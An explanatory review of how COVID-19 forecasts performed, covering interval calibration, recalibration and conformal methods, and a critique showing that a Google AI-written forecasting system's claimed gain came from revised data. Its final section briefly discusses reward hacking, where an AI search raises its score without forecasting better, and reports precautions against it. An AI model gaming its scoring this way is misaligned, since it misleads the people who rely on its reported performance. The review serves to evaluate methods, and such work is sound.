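In 2020 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and the statisticians Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner published *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, which listed many predictions that had turned out badly wrong, some by a factor of ten or more. *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, a blog post from June 2020, discusses the paper together with one by Nassim Taleb, who writes about risk. Taleb thought both the forecasters and their critics were mistaken. He objected to forecasting a pandemic with a single number, because a single number gives little information about what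 could happen in a "fat-tailed" process, where extreme outcomes are not very rare.

The criticism was circulating before the Hub began collecting case forecasts in July 2020, but the Hub's later record partly supports it. For cases two to four weeks ahead, most teams did not beat a forecast of no change, and even the best forecasts were unreliable in surges. For deaths, "failed" is too strong, since the ensemble beat the baseline clearly and in every state. The Hub's quantiles describe a range of outcomes, which in principle meets Taleb's objection, but the case intervals were too narrow when an extreme outcome was most likely.

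Reich and colleagues replied to this kind of criticism in September 2021, when they announced the shorter horizons. They wrote that they had expected long-range forecasting to be very hard, and that the Hub's archive now let them document its failures as well as its successes. They also argued that these failures should not discredit other kinds of modeling. Models had helped people follow current trends, estimate the true death toll and see which groups were most at risk. Modelers had also used longer-term projections, based on explicit assumptions, to warn of new summer waves.

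This is a fair defence of epidemic modeling, but most of it isn't about case forecasts. Reich and colleagues largely agree with the critics on case forecasts, and they withdrew the forecasts that had done worst. Chharia and colleagues remain concerned that publishing forecasts on a CDC website made them look officially endorsed. The CDC added strong warnings to its forecasts, but it published them for more than a year before it stopped.

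Reich points out that an outbreak forecast, unlike a weather forecast, could change what it predicts. If a forecast of rising cases persuades people to stay at home, it may turn out too high because they acted on it. This could explain some forecasts that were too high near a peak, but not the more serious failures, because forecasts were generally too low when cases were rising.

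## Prediction intervals that were too narrow: European evidence and attempted repairs

European case forecasters were overconfident too, at least beyond one week ahead. In March 2021, researchers funded by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control opened a European Forecast Hub modelled on the American one. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the hub's first year of forecasts, from 8 March 2021 to 7 March 2022, which included the Delta and Omicron waves.

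Anyone could submit forecasts to the European Hub of weekly cases and deaths in 32 countries, one to four weeks ahead. Teams could give up to 23 quantiles, whereas the American Hub asked for seven for cases. The outcomes came from Johns Hopkins data, and the baseline was again a forecast of no change. The evaluation covers 29 of the 48 models, plus the European Hub's ensemble.

For cases, the ensemble's median relative WIS across countries rose from 0.62 at one week to 0.90 at four weeks. For deaths, it rose only from 0.69 to 0.76. Single models did much worse, with a median score of 1.04 for cases and deaths together, so the typical model was slightly worse than a forecast of no change.

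The way the Hub combined forecasts contributed to the weak four-week result. Until 26 July 2021 it took the mean of the teams' quantiles, and a few outlying forecasts made its intervals extremely wide. It then switched to the median. When Sherratt and colleagues rebuilt both versions for the whole year, the mean scored 12% worse than the baseline on cases at four weeks, while the median scored 22% better. At one week the two scored almost the same.

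One week ahead, the ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals for cases contained about 50% and 95% of outcomes. Coverage fell further below those levels as the horizon lengthened. Even the one-week result may overstate how well the intervals worked in real time, because the team excluded forecasts for any week whose count officials later revised by more than 5%, and for the week after it. Real-time forecasts were most likely to go wrong in those weeks.

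Sherratt and colleagues attribute the decline to how quickly the virus spreads. People typically develop symptoms less than a week after the person who infected them, so a case forecast more than two weeks ahead is valid only if transmission and testing both stay stable, which they often did not in Europe that year.

### When people beat the models

*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) describes a smaller experiment that tested whether people could forecast better than models. Volunteers forecast weekly cases and deaths from 12 October 2020 to 1 March 2021. Each person set the median and width of a forecast on a web page, and the team then averaged their quantiles.

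Only 32 people contributed to the crowd forecasts, 17 of them self-described experts, and most dropped out after one attempt. A typical forecast combined predictions from six people. Only two forecasters, both study authors, took part every week.

The crowd forecasts still beat the models on cases at every horizon. Two weeks ahead, their weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) was 0.89 times that of an ensemble of the other models in the German and Polish Hub, which combined about five models on average. The team's own epidemic model, which carried the latest growth rate forward, had a WIS 1.40 times the ensemble's.

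The crowd's intervals were far too narrow. Two weeks ahead, its 50% intervals contained 36% of outcomes and its 90% intervals 55%. Four weeks ahead, they contained 5% and 38%. Two countries and 21 weeks gave only about 40 outcomes at each horizon, so 5% is roughly two outcomes. The web page showed everyone a default forecast of no change, with a width based on the last four weekly changes, and the crowd's intervals were noticeably narrower than the default. The models' intervals were also too narrow. The epidemic model had larger errors than the crowd but better coverage, because its intervals widened quickly with the horizon.

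The crowd's advantage probably came from information that the models lacked. Germany began a partial lockdown on 2 November 2020, and a model that uses only past counts can't respond to a lockdown until the counts change. On 11 November, Germany also tightened its testing criteria, which could lower the case count even if infections stayed the same. None of the forecasts predicted that month's turn from rising to falling cases, but the crowd adjusted fastest and the Hub ensemble slowest.

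The results for deaths fit this explanation. The number of recent cases, the most useful information about future deaths, was already in the data, and the crowd's WIS for deaths was 26% worse than the ensemble's. Bosse and colleagues caution that with so few people and models the result may not generalize. The extra information also didn't help the crowd estimate uncertainty. Someone who hears about a lockdown can guess that cases will fall, but not how soon or how fast, and the crowd's intervals were too narrow to allow for that.

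### Epidemic models and statistical models

Models that represent how infections spread might be expected to give more realistic intervals than models that only use patterns in past counts. In *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds on weekly cases in six large American states from March 2020 to March 2021. They trained each model on the previous two months and forecast one and two weeks ahead.

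| Model | How it works | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| EpiEstim | Multiplies recent infections by an estimated reproduction number | Too narrow |
| EpiNow2 | The same, with reporting delays and more random variation | Good coverage |
| SARIMA | Autoregression on changes from a week earlier | Too narrow |
| Prophet | Trend line whose slope can change, plus a weekday pattern | Too narrow |
| Gaussian process | Assumes that counts close together in time are similar | Good coverage |

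The Gaussian process had the lowest error overall, though its small lead over SARIMA and EpiEstim at two weeks may have been due to chance. One model of each kind had good coverage, so knowledge of how the disease spreads was neither necessary nor sufficient for good coverage. The two epidemic models probably differed because EpiEstim's forecasts used a Poisson distribution, while EpiNow2's used a negative binomial, which allows for more variation.

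Even the better intervals might have missed the actual case counts more often in real-time use, because Banholzer and colleagues worked retrospectively with data as of January 2022. In Arizona, most of the models also overshot the January 2021 peak when forecasting two weeks ahead.

Local forecasts were still overconfident in a later European study. *Predicting subnational incidence of COVID-19 cases and deaths in EU countries* (Robert, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) forecast cases in small regions of France, Czechia and Italy on 25 weekly dates from October 2022 to April 2023. Its model predicts each region's cases from recent cases there and nearby, adjusted for vaccination, testing and variants.

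The forecasts were checked by calculating, for each outcome, the probability they had given to that number of cases or fewer. If forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the intervals are too narrow, too many of the probabilities fall near 0 or 1 and a chart of them is U-shaped, as it was for both France and Czechia. In Italy the intervals were slightly too wide one week ahead, about right at two weeks, and too narrow after that.

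### Why the intervals were too narrow

Many models set the width of their prediction intervals from recent errors, which are small just before a wave. If weekly counts have stayed within 5% of one another for two months, training data from those two months contain no evidence that cases can double in a fortnight. The Delphi autoregression was trained on only three weeks of outcomes. A longer history includes earlier surges, but it makes the intervals too wide in quiet periods, as those of the American Hub's baseline were.

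Epidemics also grow by multiplication. If a place has 1,000 cases this week and each week's count can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.25 times the previous week's, the range after one week is 800 to 1,250. If the growth rate stays at either extreme for four weeks, the range becomes 410 to 2,441, which is 4.5 times as wide. A model that adds an independent error of fixed size each week would only double the width over those four weeks, and would use the same width at 10,000 cases as at 1,000.

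New variants and changes in behaviour alter the growth rate, but many models assume that it will stay the same. Prediction intervals based only on random variation around the current trend leave out these changes. Robert and colleagues ran separate scenarios in which transmission rose or fell by 20% or 40%, because their ordinary forecasts covered too narrow a range beyond two weeks. For example, if each infected person infects 1.2 others instead of 1, and each round of infection takes five days, cases after four weeks are about 2.8 times as high.

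Forecasters also tend to treat the latest count as exact. Suppose a model's own errors have a standard deviation of 100 cases, and later revisions to the latest count have a standard deviation of 75. If the model gives that count a weight of 1.3, the revisions add an error with a standard deviation of 97.5 cases. If the two errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is about 140 cases, so an interval that ignores revisions is about 30% too narrow. Large revisions were common in Europe. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) removed 13% of the weekly case counts because the Hub had marked them as anomalous or they were negative.

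National prediction intervals can also be too narrow because forecasts for many places miss in the same direction at once. Robert and colleagues produced a national forecast for France by adding up forecasts for 846 groups (94 regions times nine age groups). Their central forecasts were about as good as the European Hub's, but reported cases fell outside their 95% intervals more often. They attribute this to the adding up, since random errors in hundreds of groups largely cancel out, which narrows the national interval.

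Suppose each of the 846 groups has a forecast of 100 cases with a standard deviation of 50. If the errors are independent, the national total of 84,600 has a standard deviation of 1,454, or 1.7%. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 13,447, or 16%. A new variant raises cases everywhere, so the errors are correlated.

### Thousands of forecasts, few independent tests

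Shared errors also limit how much an evaluation can prove. If $n$ forecasts have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as informative as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. For 3,143 counties in one week and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 10. For 50 states and a correlation of 0.3, it is about three.

Correlation between counties makes observed coverage much noisier. If the misses of 95% intervals were independent across 3,143 counties, chance would typically move observed coverage by only 0.4 percentage points, so a result of 88% would be strong evidence that the intervals were too narrow. With a correlation $\rho$ of 0.1 between misses, chance would typically move it by 7 points, and a single week at 88% would be very weak evidence. Adding counties would hardly help, because the effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot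 exceed $1/\rho$.

Four-week forecasts made on consecutive Mondays also overlap by three weeks, so one unexpected event can spoil several in a row. An evaluation of millions of forecasts from three waves is therefore strong evidence about those waves but much weaker evidence about the next one.

Researchers can allow for this by treating time periods, rather than places, as the unit of analysis. *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), which evaluates forecasts for municipalities, bases its tests on the sequence of monthly scores. It estimates uncertainty by resampling blocks of three consecutive months and checks the result with blocks of six and twelve. Blocks keep neighbouring months together, so a run of poor forecasts isn't mistaken for several unrelated failures. Sherratt and colleagues ran no significance tests on the European models because they considered it unclear how best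 to test so many.

### Working on a logarithmic scale

Because cases grow multiplicatively, a natural remedy is to forecast the logarithm of the count. An interval of fixed width on the log scale spans a fixed ratio of case counts, so it widens as the forecast rises. With a factor of 1.5 either way, the interval is 667–1,500 around a forecast of 1,000 and 6,667–15,000 around 10,000. It can still be too narrow if the factor is too small. All three of Banholzer's statistical models used logarithms, but the intervals from SARIMA and Prophet were still too narrow.

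Scoring on a logarithmic scale is a separate idea, which Bosse and colleagues recommend as a supplement to the ordinary WIS. They take the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before calculating the score. If cases grow exponentially, the error of a central forecast $t$ weeks ahead is then

$$|\log \hat y_t - \log y_t| = t\,|\hat r - r|$$

where $r$ is the actual average growth rate and $\hat r$ the forecast one. The score therefore measures how well the forecaster predicted growth, whatever the size of the place.

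The ordinary score penalizes overestimates of growth more than underestimates of the same size. Suppose cases stay at 1,000 for four weeks. A forecast that assumed growth of 0.1 a week on the logarithmic scale would be 492 cases too high, and one that assumed an equal decline would be 330 too low. The score penalizes the first about 50% more, although both errors are 0.4 on the logarithmic scale.

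Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models from the European Hub on a logarithmic scale, using forecasts from March 2021 to December 2022. The rankings changed noticeably, though the Hub's ensemble stayed first. The logarithmic scale gave more weight to missing the start of a rise and less to overshooting a peak. On the ordinary scale, a forecast ten times as large typically had a weighted interval score (WIS) about 7.5 times as high. Taking logarithms removed most of this dependence on forecast size.

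Zero has no logarithm, so the team added 1 to every number. But a forecast of one case when three occur then receives about the same penalty as a forecast of 1,000 when 2,000 occur. Adding a larger number, such as 10, reduces this problem. If an evaluator instead calculates the ordinary score first and then takes its logarithm, the result is no longer a proper score and rewards overconfidence. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, forecasters scored best under this method by stating a spread of 0.9 when the true spread was 1.

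Logarithmic scoring can't repair coverage by itself, because an outcome inside an interval stays inside when both are converted to logarithms. It changes which failures count most, and so which models an evaluator will prefer or a training program will select.

### Recalibration from past errors

A forecaster whose intervals have been too narrow can widen them to match the record. Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, developed a method that needs only a model's past forecasts and the outcomes. It uses the same probabilities as the French and Czech charts. If $F(y)$ is the probability that the original forecast gives to $y$ cases or fewer, the corrected probability is

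$$F^*(y) = G\big(F(y)\big)$$

where $G(p)$ is the share of past outcomes for which that probability was $p$ or less.

Suppose only 75% of past outcomes fell at or below the model's 0.9 quantile, and 90% fell at or below its 0.98 quantile. The method then uses the old 0.98 quantile as the new 0.9 quantile, which raises the upper end of the interval. If past forecasts were too low on average, the method also raises the median.

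With little data, $G$ would reproduce chance patterns in the past record. Rumack and colleagues therefore combined three corrections: one that follows the record closely, one that fits a smooth curve to it, and one that leaves the forecast unchanged. They chose the weights that gave the best score on past forecasts.

They tested the method on 27 influenza models over nine American seasons. For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, it improved accuracy for almost every model and brought all but two close to perfect calibration. Combining the models first and then recalibrating the result worked better than recalibrating each model before combining them. Recalibrating the combined forecast improved it about as much as making it two days later would have.

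Covid-19 forecasters could not have used this correction in 2020. Rumack and colleagues note that cautious forecasts are too low before a peak and too high after it, so they corrected each forecast using only forecasts from within three weeks of the same date in other seasons. Covid-19 had no other seasons yet, and its waves didn't come at regular times of year. The influenza test was also easier than real-time use because it used later seasons to correct forecasts for earlier ones.

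Without matching seasons, a forecaster would have to pool errors from rises and falls. The correction would then widen the interval on both sides but leave the median roughly unchanged. That would improve average coverage, but the forecast would still be too low in the next rise.

### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction also sets an interval's width from past errors, without assuming they follow a particular distribution. In the simplest version, a forecaster with 99 past errors ranks them by size and uses the 90th smallest as the distance from the forecast to each end of a 90% interval. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, the interval will contain the outcome at least 90% of the time.

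In a surge, the next error is much more likely to be among the largest. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how far coverage can fall, using business data that the pandemic disrupted. Intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained 84% to 100% before the disruption, depending on the task, and 12% to 100% afterwards.

Statisticians have therefore developed versions of conformal prediction that adjust the interval after every outcome. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) describes one in which the forecaster uses a higher percentile of past errors after a miss, when the outcome falls outside the interval, and a slightly lower one after a success. The size of the step is hard to choose. With a 90% target and a step of 0.05, each miss raises the percentile by 4.5 points, so three misses in a row take it from 90 to above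 100, and the interval becomes infinite.

In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) run eight step sizes side by side and give more weight to those that have done well recently. They tested this on one-week-ahead forecasts of average daily cases in American counties, using a linear regression on three past case values and three past values of the Facebook survey. They report that the intervals adapted well to the changing data.

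Critics object that such methods may reach the right average coverage by alternating between intervals that are too narrow and too wide. Gibbs and Candès found no sign of this, but their evidence comes from simulations and share prices, not Covid-19 cases.

### An interval adapting through a surge

A simpler rule adjusts the width directly. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, call it quantile tracking. If $q_t$ is the distance from the forecast to each end of the interval, and $\alpha$ is the share of outcomes that should fall outside, then

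$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{miss}_t - \alpha)$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the speed. For an 80% interval with $\eta = 250$, a miss adds 200 cases to $q$ and a success subtracts 50. The table applies the rule to an invented surge. Each forecast is simply the previous week's count, and $q$ starts at 200.

| Week | Forecast | Adaptive interval | Cases reported | Adaptive | Fixed at ±200 |
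|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800–1,200 | 1,050 | Inside | Inside |
| 2 | 1,050 | 900–1,200 | 1,300 | Missed | Missed |
| 3 | 1,300 | 950–1,650 | 1,700 | Missed | Missed |
| 4 | 1,700 | 1,150–2,250 | 2,300 | Missed | Missed |
| 5 | 2,300 | 1,550–3,050 | 3,000 | Inside | Missed |
| 6 | 3,000 | 2,300–3,700 | 3,150 | Inside | Inside |
| 7 | 3,150 | 2,500–3,800 | 2,700 | Inside | Missed |
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,100–3,300 | 2,250 | Inside | Missed |
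| 9 | 2,250 | 1,700–2,800 | 1,900 | Inside | Missed |
| 10 | 1,900 | 1,400–2,400 | 1,800 | Inside | Inside |

The adaptive interval contains seven of the ten outcomes and the fixed one contains three, but the adaptive interval is 2.5 times as wide on average (1,000 cases instead of 400). It still has a better average interval score, which adds the width to ten times the distance of any miss, so lower is better. The adaptive interval scores 1,200 and the fixed one 2,200. Most of this improvement comes from the extra width. A constant ±500 would have contained eight outcomes and scored 1,300, but nobody could have known in week 1 that 500 was the right number.

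The adaptive interval missed three times in a row at the start of the rise, when a health officer most needed a warning. It then stayed wide after the danger had passed, and would need five more successes to return to ±200. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set $\eta$ to a tenth of the largest recent error, which makes the interval adjust much more slowly than in the table. With that setting, intervals from this rule alone would have contained only four of the ten outcomes.

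The delay grows with the forecast horizon. If these were four-week forecasts, the miss in week 2 could not widen any interval before the one for week 6, when the surge was already peaking.

Quantile tracking guarantees that, if no error exceeds $b$, the share of misses over $T$ weeks differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(b+\eta)/(\eta T)$. In the example, with errors of up to 700, coverage over a year would be within about 7 percentage points of 80%. But the guarantee applies only to the average, so the about ten misses in a year with 80% coverage could all fall in one surge.

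Angelopoulos and colleagues try to shorten the delay by adding a second model that predicts the next errors. They tested the full method on the American Hub's four-week forecasts of deaths, not cases, in California. During ten weeks of the 2020–21 winter wave, the ensemble's 80% intervals contained only two outcomes, while the adjusted intervals contained seven.

The second model used forecasts, cases and deaths from all 50 states. Most states had their winter wave at about the same time, so errors in other states provided more evidence of underprediction but little early warning. Recent cases could warn of a rise in deaths, but case forecasters lack such a signal, so the method may help them less.

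## Google's AI-written forecasting program and the revised-data error

In May 2026 *Nature* published a Google study in which an AI system wrote Covid-19 forecasting programs that appeared to beat the Forecast Hub's ensemble by 11%. The programs forecast hospital admissions, not cases, although the paper in one place describes the task as predicting "COVID cases". The original Hub stopped forecasting cases in early 2023 and closed on 1 May 2024. The CDC coordinated a new hub in the 2024–25 season, where teams forecast admissions.

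### How the system writes a forecasting program

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, by Eser Aygün and colleagues, calls the system Empirical Research Assistance, or ERA. It combines a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with a tree search, which decides which of many attempts to develop further. ERA can work on any task whose results a computer can score. For Covid-19, the steps were:

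1. The researchers gave the language model a description of the task, the data and the scoring rule, which was the WIS.
2. The model wrote a forecasting program, and a computer ran it and scored its forecasts for a set of past weeks.
3. The search picked one of the programs written so far, and the model rewrote it in the light of its code, score and output.
4. The new program joined the tree as a branch of the old one, and the process continued until the tree held 2,000 programs.
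5. The program with the best score made the forecasts.

If the search always picked the current best program, it could get stuck on an idea that had nothing more to give. It therefore picks the program with the highest value of

$$\text{rank score} + \frac{c}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V}$$

Here $n$ is the number of programs in the tree, $V$ is 1 plus the number of descendants a program has, and $N$ is the sum of all the $V$s. The team set $c$ to 1. Suppose the tree holds 100 programs, $N$ is 400, and rank scores run from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best. If the best program has 38 descendants, its value is 1 + 0.2/40 = 1.005. A program with a rank score of 0.92 and no descendants has a value of 0.92 + 0.2/2 = 1.02, so the search would pick it over the best one.

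To test whether the search helped, the team compared it with the best of many independent attempts. On a flu forecasting task, the search reached a lower WIS with all five language models they tried, by 0.6% to 21%. But these scores are for the weeks the search was optimizing on, so they show that ERA is good at lowering a score, which is easier than forecasting new weeks well.

### The claim of an 11% improvement

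Aygün and colleagues repeated the search every two weeks, which produced 14 programs for the season. Each search optimized the WIS over six weekly forecast dates, and the winning program then made forecasts from the next three dates. For example, the program that won on the dates from 5 October to 9 November 2024 made forecasts from 16, 23 and 30 November. Like the Hub's teams, the programs gave 23 quantiles for the current week and each of the three weeks after it, in 52 states and territories. The programs used only past admissions and population figures.

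Over the season, these forecasts had a mean WIS of 25.9, against 29.1 for the CDC ensemble. That is the 11%.

The paper's abstract leads with a different result, that ERA generated 14 models that outperformed the ensemble. These are separate from the 14 programs above. The team had also asked ERA to rebuild eight of the Hub's models from their short public descriptions, combine them in pairs, and try ideas from two other Google AI tools. Ten of the 14 successful models were combinations, and the best joined an epidemic model to a simple forecast based on historical averages.

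The evidence for them is thin, because the comparison covers only three forecast dates, 5, 12 and 19 April 2025. Its 624 forecasts (three dates, four horizons and 52 places) all come from the same few weeks. The program that ERA had selected for those dates in the season-long test did worse on them than the CDC ensemble. When a referee asked about this, the team replied that they had chosen the dates blindly and had happened on a poor period for that program (*Nature* published the exchange in its *Peer Review File*). That is believable, but such a short period could also have made other models look unusually good. The best model had also come second on the six earlier dates used for selection, which counts in its favour.

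### What the referees asked

The same referee, whom the Google team called a domain expert, worried that a program could also score well by luck when admissions are low and steady, just by predicting a low number with narrow intervals. The referee asked for charts of the forecasts. The team added them and said they showed real gains in accuracy across different places and phases of the epidemic.

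Another referee asked about reward hacking, where an AI system raises its score without doing the task better. The team answered that they had kept the test scores separate from the search. This sensible precaution stops the search from tuning its programs to the test results, but it doesn't stop the programs from using later information contained in their input data.

None of the referees mentioned data revisions in their reports. Aygün and colleagues do disclose the problem near the end of their methods section, where they write that they used the data available on 1 May 2025 for the entire season, "thus ignoring potential differences in data available at the date of forecast". (The test dates run to late May, so the team must have added later data to score the last forecasts.) They did not estimate how large those differences were.

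### How unequal data create a false gain

Hospital admission counts are often incomplete when forecasters first see them. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026), for example, compares its forecast for late October with the 3,800 admissions "so far reported" for the week ending 10 October. A team that returns to that week months later can start from a corrected count that wasn't available to real-time forecasters.

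Suppose a state first reports 400 admissions for a week and later corrects the figure to 500, and the next week's final count is also 500. Two teams use the same method, forecasting no change with a 50% interval extending 50 admissions either way and a 95% interval extending 150 either way. The table gives their WIS, calculated as in the first section.

| Data used | Team A | Team B | A's WIS relative to B's |
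|---|---|---|---|
| Both start from the first report | 53 | 53 | 1.00 |
| Both start from the corrected figure | 13 | 13 | 1.00 |
| A starts from the corrected figure, B from the first report | 13 | 53 | 0.25 |

In the last row, Team A's score is four times better, although its method is no better. The Google comparison is unequal in the same way because ERA's programs had the corrected figures, while the CDC ensemble combined forecasts from teams that had only the vintage data.

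The corrected figures may also have affected which programs ERA selected. In real use, a good program should rely less on the latest count, or adjust it for late reports. When the latest count is always right, doing either only reduces accuracy, so the search will tend to select programs that rely fully on the count as given.

### The re-analysis by Bracher and Funk

Johannes Bracher of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and Sebastian Funk of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine measured the effect in a re-analysis, *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, published in August 2026. "Information leakage" means that a model has used information that was not available at the time of the forecast. Bracher also led the paper on interval scores described in the first section.

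They first noticed hints of it in Google's own results. For the forecasts dated 28 December 2024, ERA's programs had a mean WIS of 49 and the ensemble 73, and that date accounted for 28% of ERA's advantage over the season. Reports from around the holidays are especially likely to be revised. Google's supplementary charts also showed ensemble forecasts that started well away from the latest admissions, particularly in Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico. This is what one would expect if the ensemble had started from a different number, though it looks like a bad forecast on a chart that shows only corrected data.

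Aygün and colleagues then shared their forecasts and data on request, and Bracher and Funk compared them with the figures available at the time. The comparison covered 1,430 state-weeks, each being one state or territory on one forecast date. In the nine state-weeks where the latest count was later revised by the most admissions, the mean WIS was 88 for Google and 189 for the ensemble. These nine account for 20% of the total difference between the two, and without them Google's 11% improvement would have been about 9%.

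They also divided all the state-weeks into five groups by how much the latest count later changed:

| Later change in the latest count | Share of state-weeks | Google's WIS relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All state-weeks | 100% | 0.89 |

Google's programs and the ensemble performed equally well where the count hardly changed, but Google's programs were 31% better where it changed by more than a quarter. Grouping by the change in the number of admissions, rather than the percentage change, gave a similar result, with a relative WIS of 1.01 for changes of at most one admission and 0.81 for changes of more than 25. This last group made up about a fifth of the state-weeks and produced roughly three-quarters of Google's advantage, as calculated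 from the published ratios.

Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the entire gain. The table doesn't quite prove that, though leakage probably explains most of the gain.

 

Google's programs were 8% better where the count changed by only 1% to 5%, which is a large advantage to attribute to such small corrections. They were 6% better across all state-weeks with changes of up to 10%. But in large states a small percentage can mean dozens of admissions, and the WIS is measured in admissions. When the state-weeks are grouped by the number of admissions the count changed by, instead of the percentage, Google's advantage is only 2% for all changes of up to ten admissions.

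The groups also differ in other ways, because a change of at most one admission is most likely in a small state with few patients, where counts vary mostly by chance and no program can do much better than another. Rerunning ERA's programs on the vintage data, as the Delphi team did with its own models, would be a more direct test, but Bracher and Funk reanalysed the existing forecasts. Still, the Delphi team found that finalized data made its case forecasts look up to 10% better, so an effect of about 11% on admissions is quite plausible.

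The dates in the *Peer Review File* suggest another possible leak. The program that forecast from 16 November had been selected partly on its forecasts from 9 November, which ran to 30 November. Unless the team cut those earlier forecasts short, the search had used some of the outcomes that the program then forecast. Any such leak can't have helped much, since the programs had no advantage where the latest count was reliable.

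Bracher and Funk don't think the method itself is bad. They call it impressive that the programs matched the CDC ensemble, though less impressive than an 11% improvement would have been. They promised to link any reply from Aygün and colleagues, but their manuscript doesn't link to one.

### The real-time test of 2025–26

Google's researchers had begun a fairer test before the criticism appeared. In February 2026 they told *Nature* that they were running a follow-up study on flu, Covid-19 and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) over the whole 2025–26 season. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*. Their co-authors include Nicholas Reich, who led the original Hub.

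This time the team submitted its forecasts to the Hubs in real time, before anyone knew the outcomes. Its programs therefore had to use the same incomplete counts as everyone else's, without later corrections.

The system had also changed. In 2024–25, ERA selected a new program every two weeks. The team told the referees that for the new season it wanted code for each disease that would work all season and in every place. Its entry, Google SAI Ensemble, combined forecasts from several AI-written programs that used different methods.

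Martinson and colleagues report that this ensemble "consistently matched or outperformed" the CDC Hubs' ensembles, and according to Bracher and Funk, it ranked first for all three diseases. This is much better evidence than the retrospective study, and it shows that AI-written programs can compete with the combined work of expert teams under real conditions. However, "matched or outperformed" covers all three diseases, so a health officer can't learn from it how much better the Covid-19 forecasts were, and ranking first doesn't establish that the forecasts were well calibrated.

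In retrospective experiments for the follow-up study, Martinson and colleagues found that scoring on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking. This may be because logarithms stop a few places with many admissions from dominating the average. The team also used an automated judge to check that each program followed the scientific theory it was supposed to implement.

The success in 2025–26 doesn't show that the 11% claimed for 2024–25 was correct. Bracher and Funk point out that the two results are compatible, because the team had substantially changed its method and forecasters' relative performance varies a lot over time.

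### Why revisions barely changed the Hub's case results

The Hub's evaluation of case forecasts is consistent with this, even though leaving out the revised weeks made almost no difference there. Every team in that evaluation had forecast in real time, so when a state's latest count was wrong, it was wrong for all of them and for the naive baseline, as in the first row of the table with Teams A and B. Revisions made everyone's forecasts worse without systematically favouring anyone.

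Revisions can still change the ranking when all the forecasters have the same data, because some methods rely more heavily on the latest count than others. These changes reflect real differences in performance. A method that forecasts better from unreliable counts is more useful to a health department, so it should rank higher in a fair test.

Revisions also seem to have been a bigger problem for admissions in 2024–25 than for state case counts in 2020–21. About 80% of the latest admission counts in Bracher and Funk's analysis later changed by more than 1%, whereas health departments revised 17% of the weekly state case counts in the Hub's evaluation, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

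Facebook's county model, COVID-LSTM and the vector autoregression for New York in 2021 had the same advantage over the Hub's teams as Google's programs did. The 11% can't be subtracted from their results, because it applies to admissions in a different season. Measuring how well the models perform without that advantage would require rerunning them on the case counts as they stood on each forecast date. Bracher and Funk recommend avoiding the problem by testing new methods in real time.
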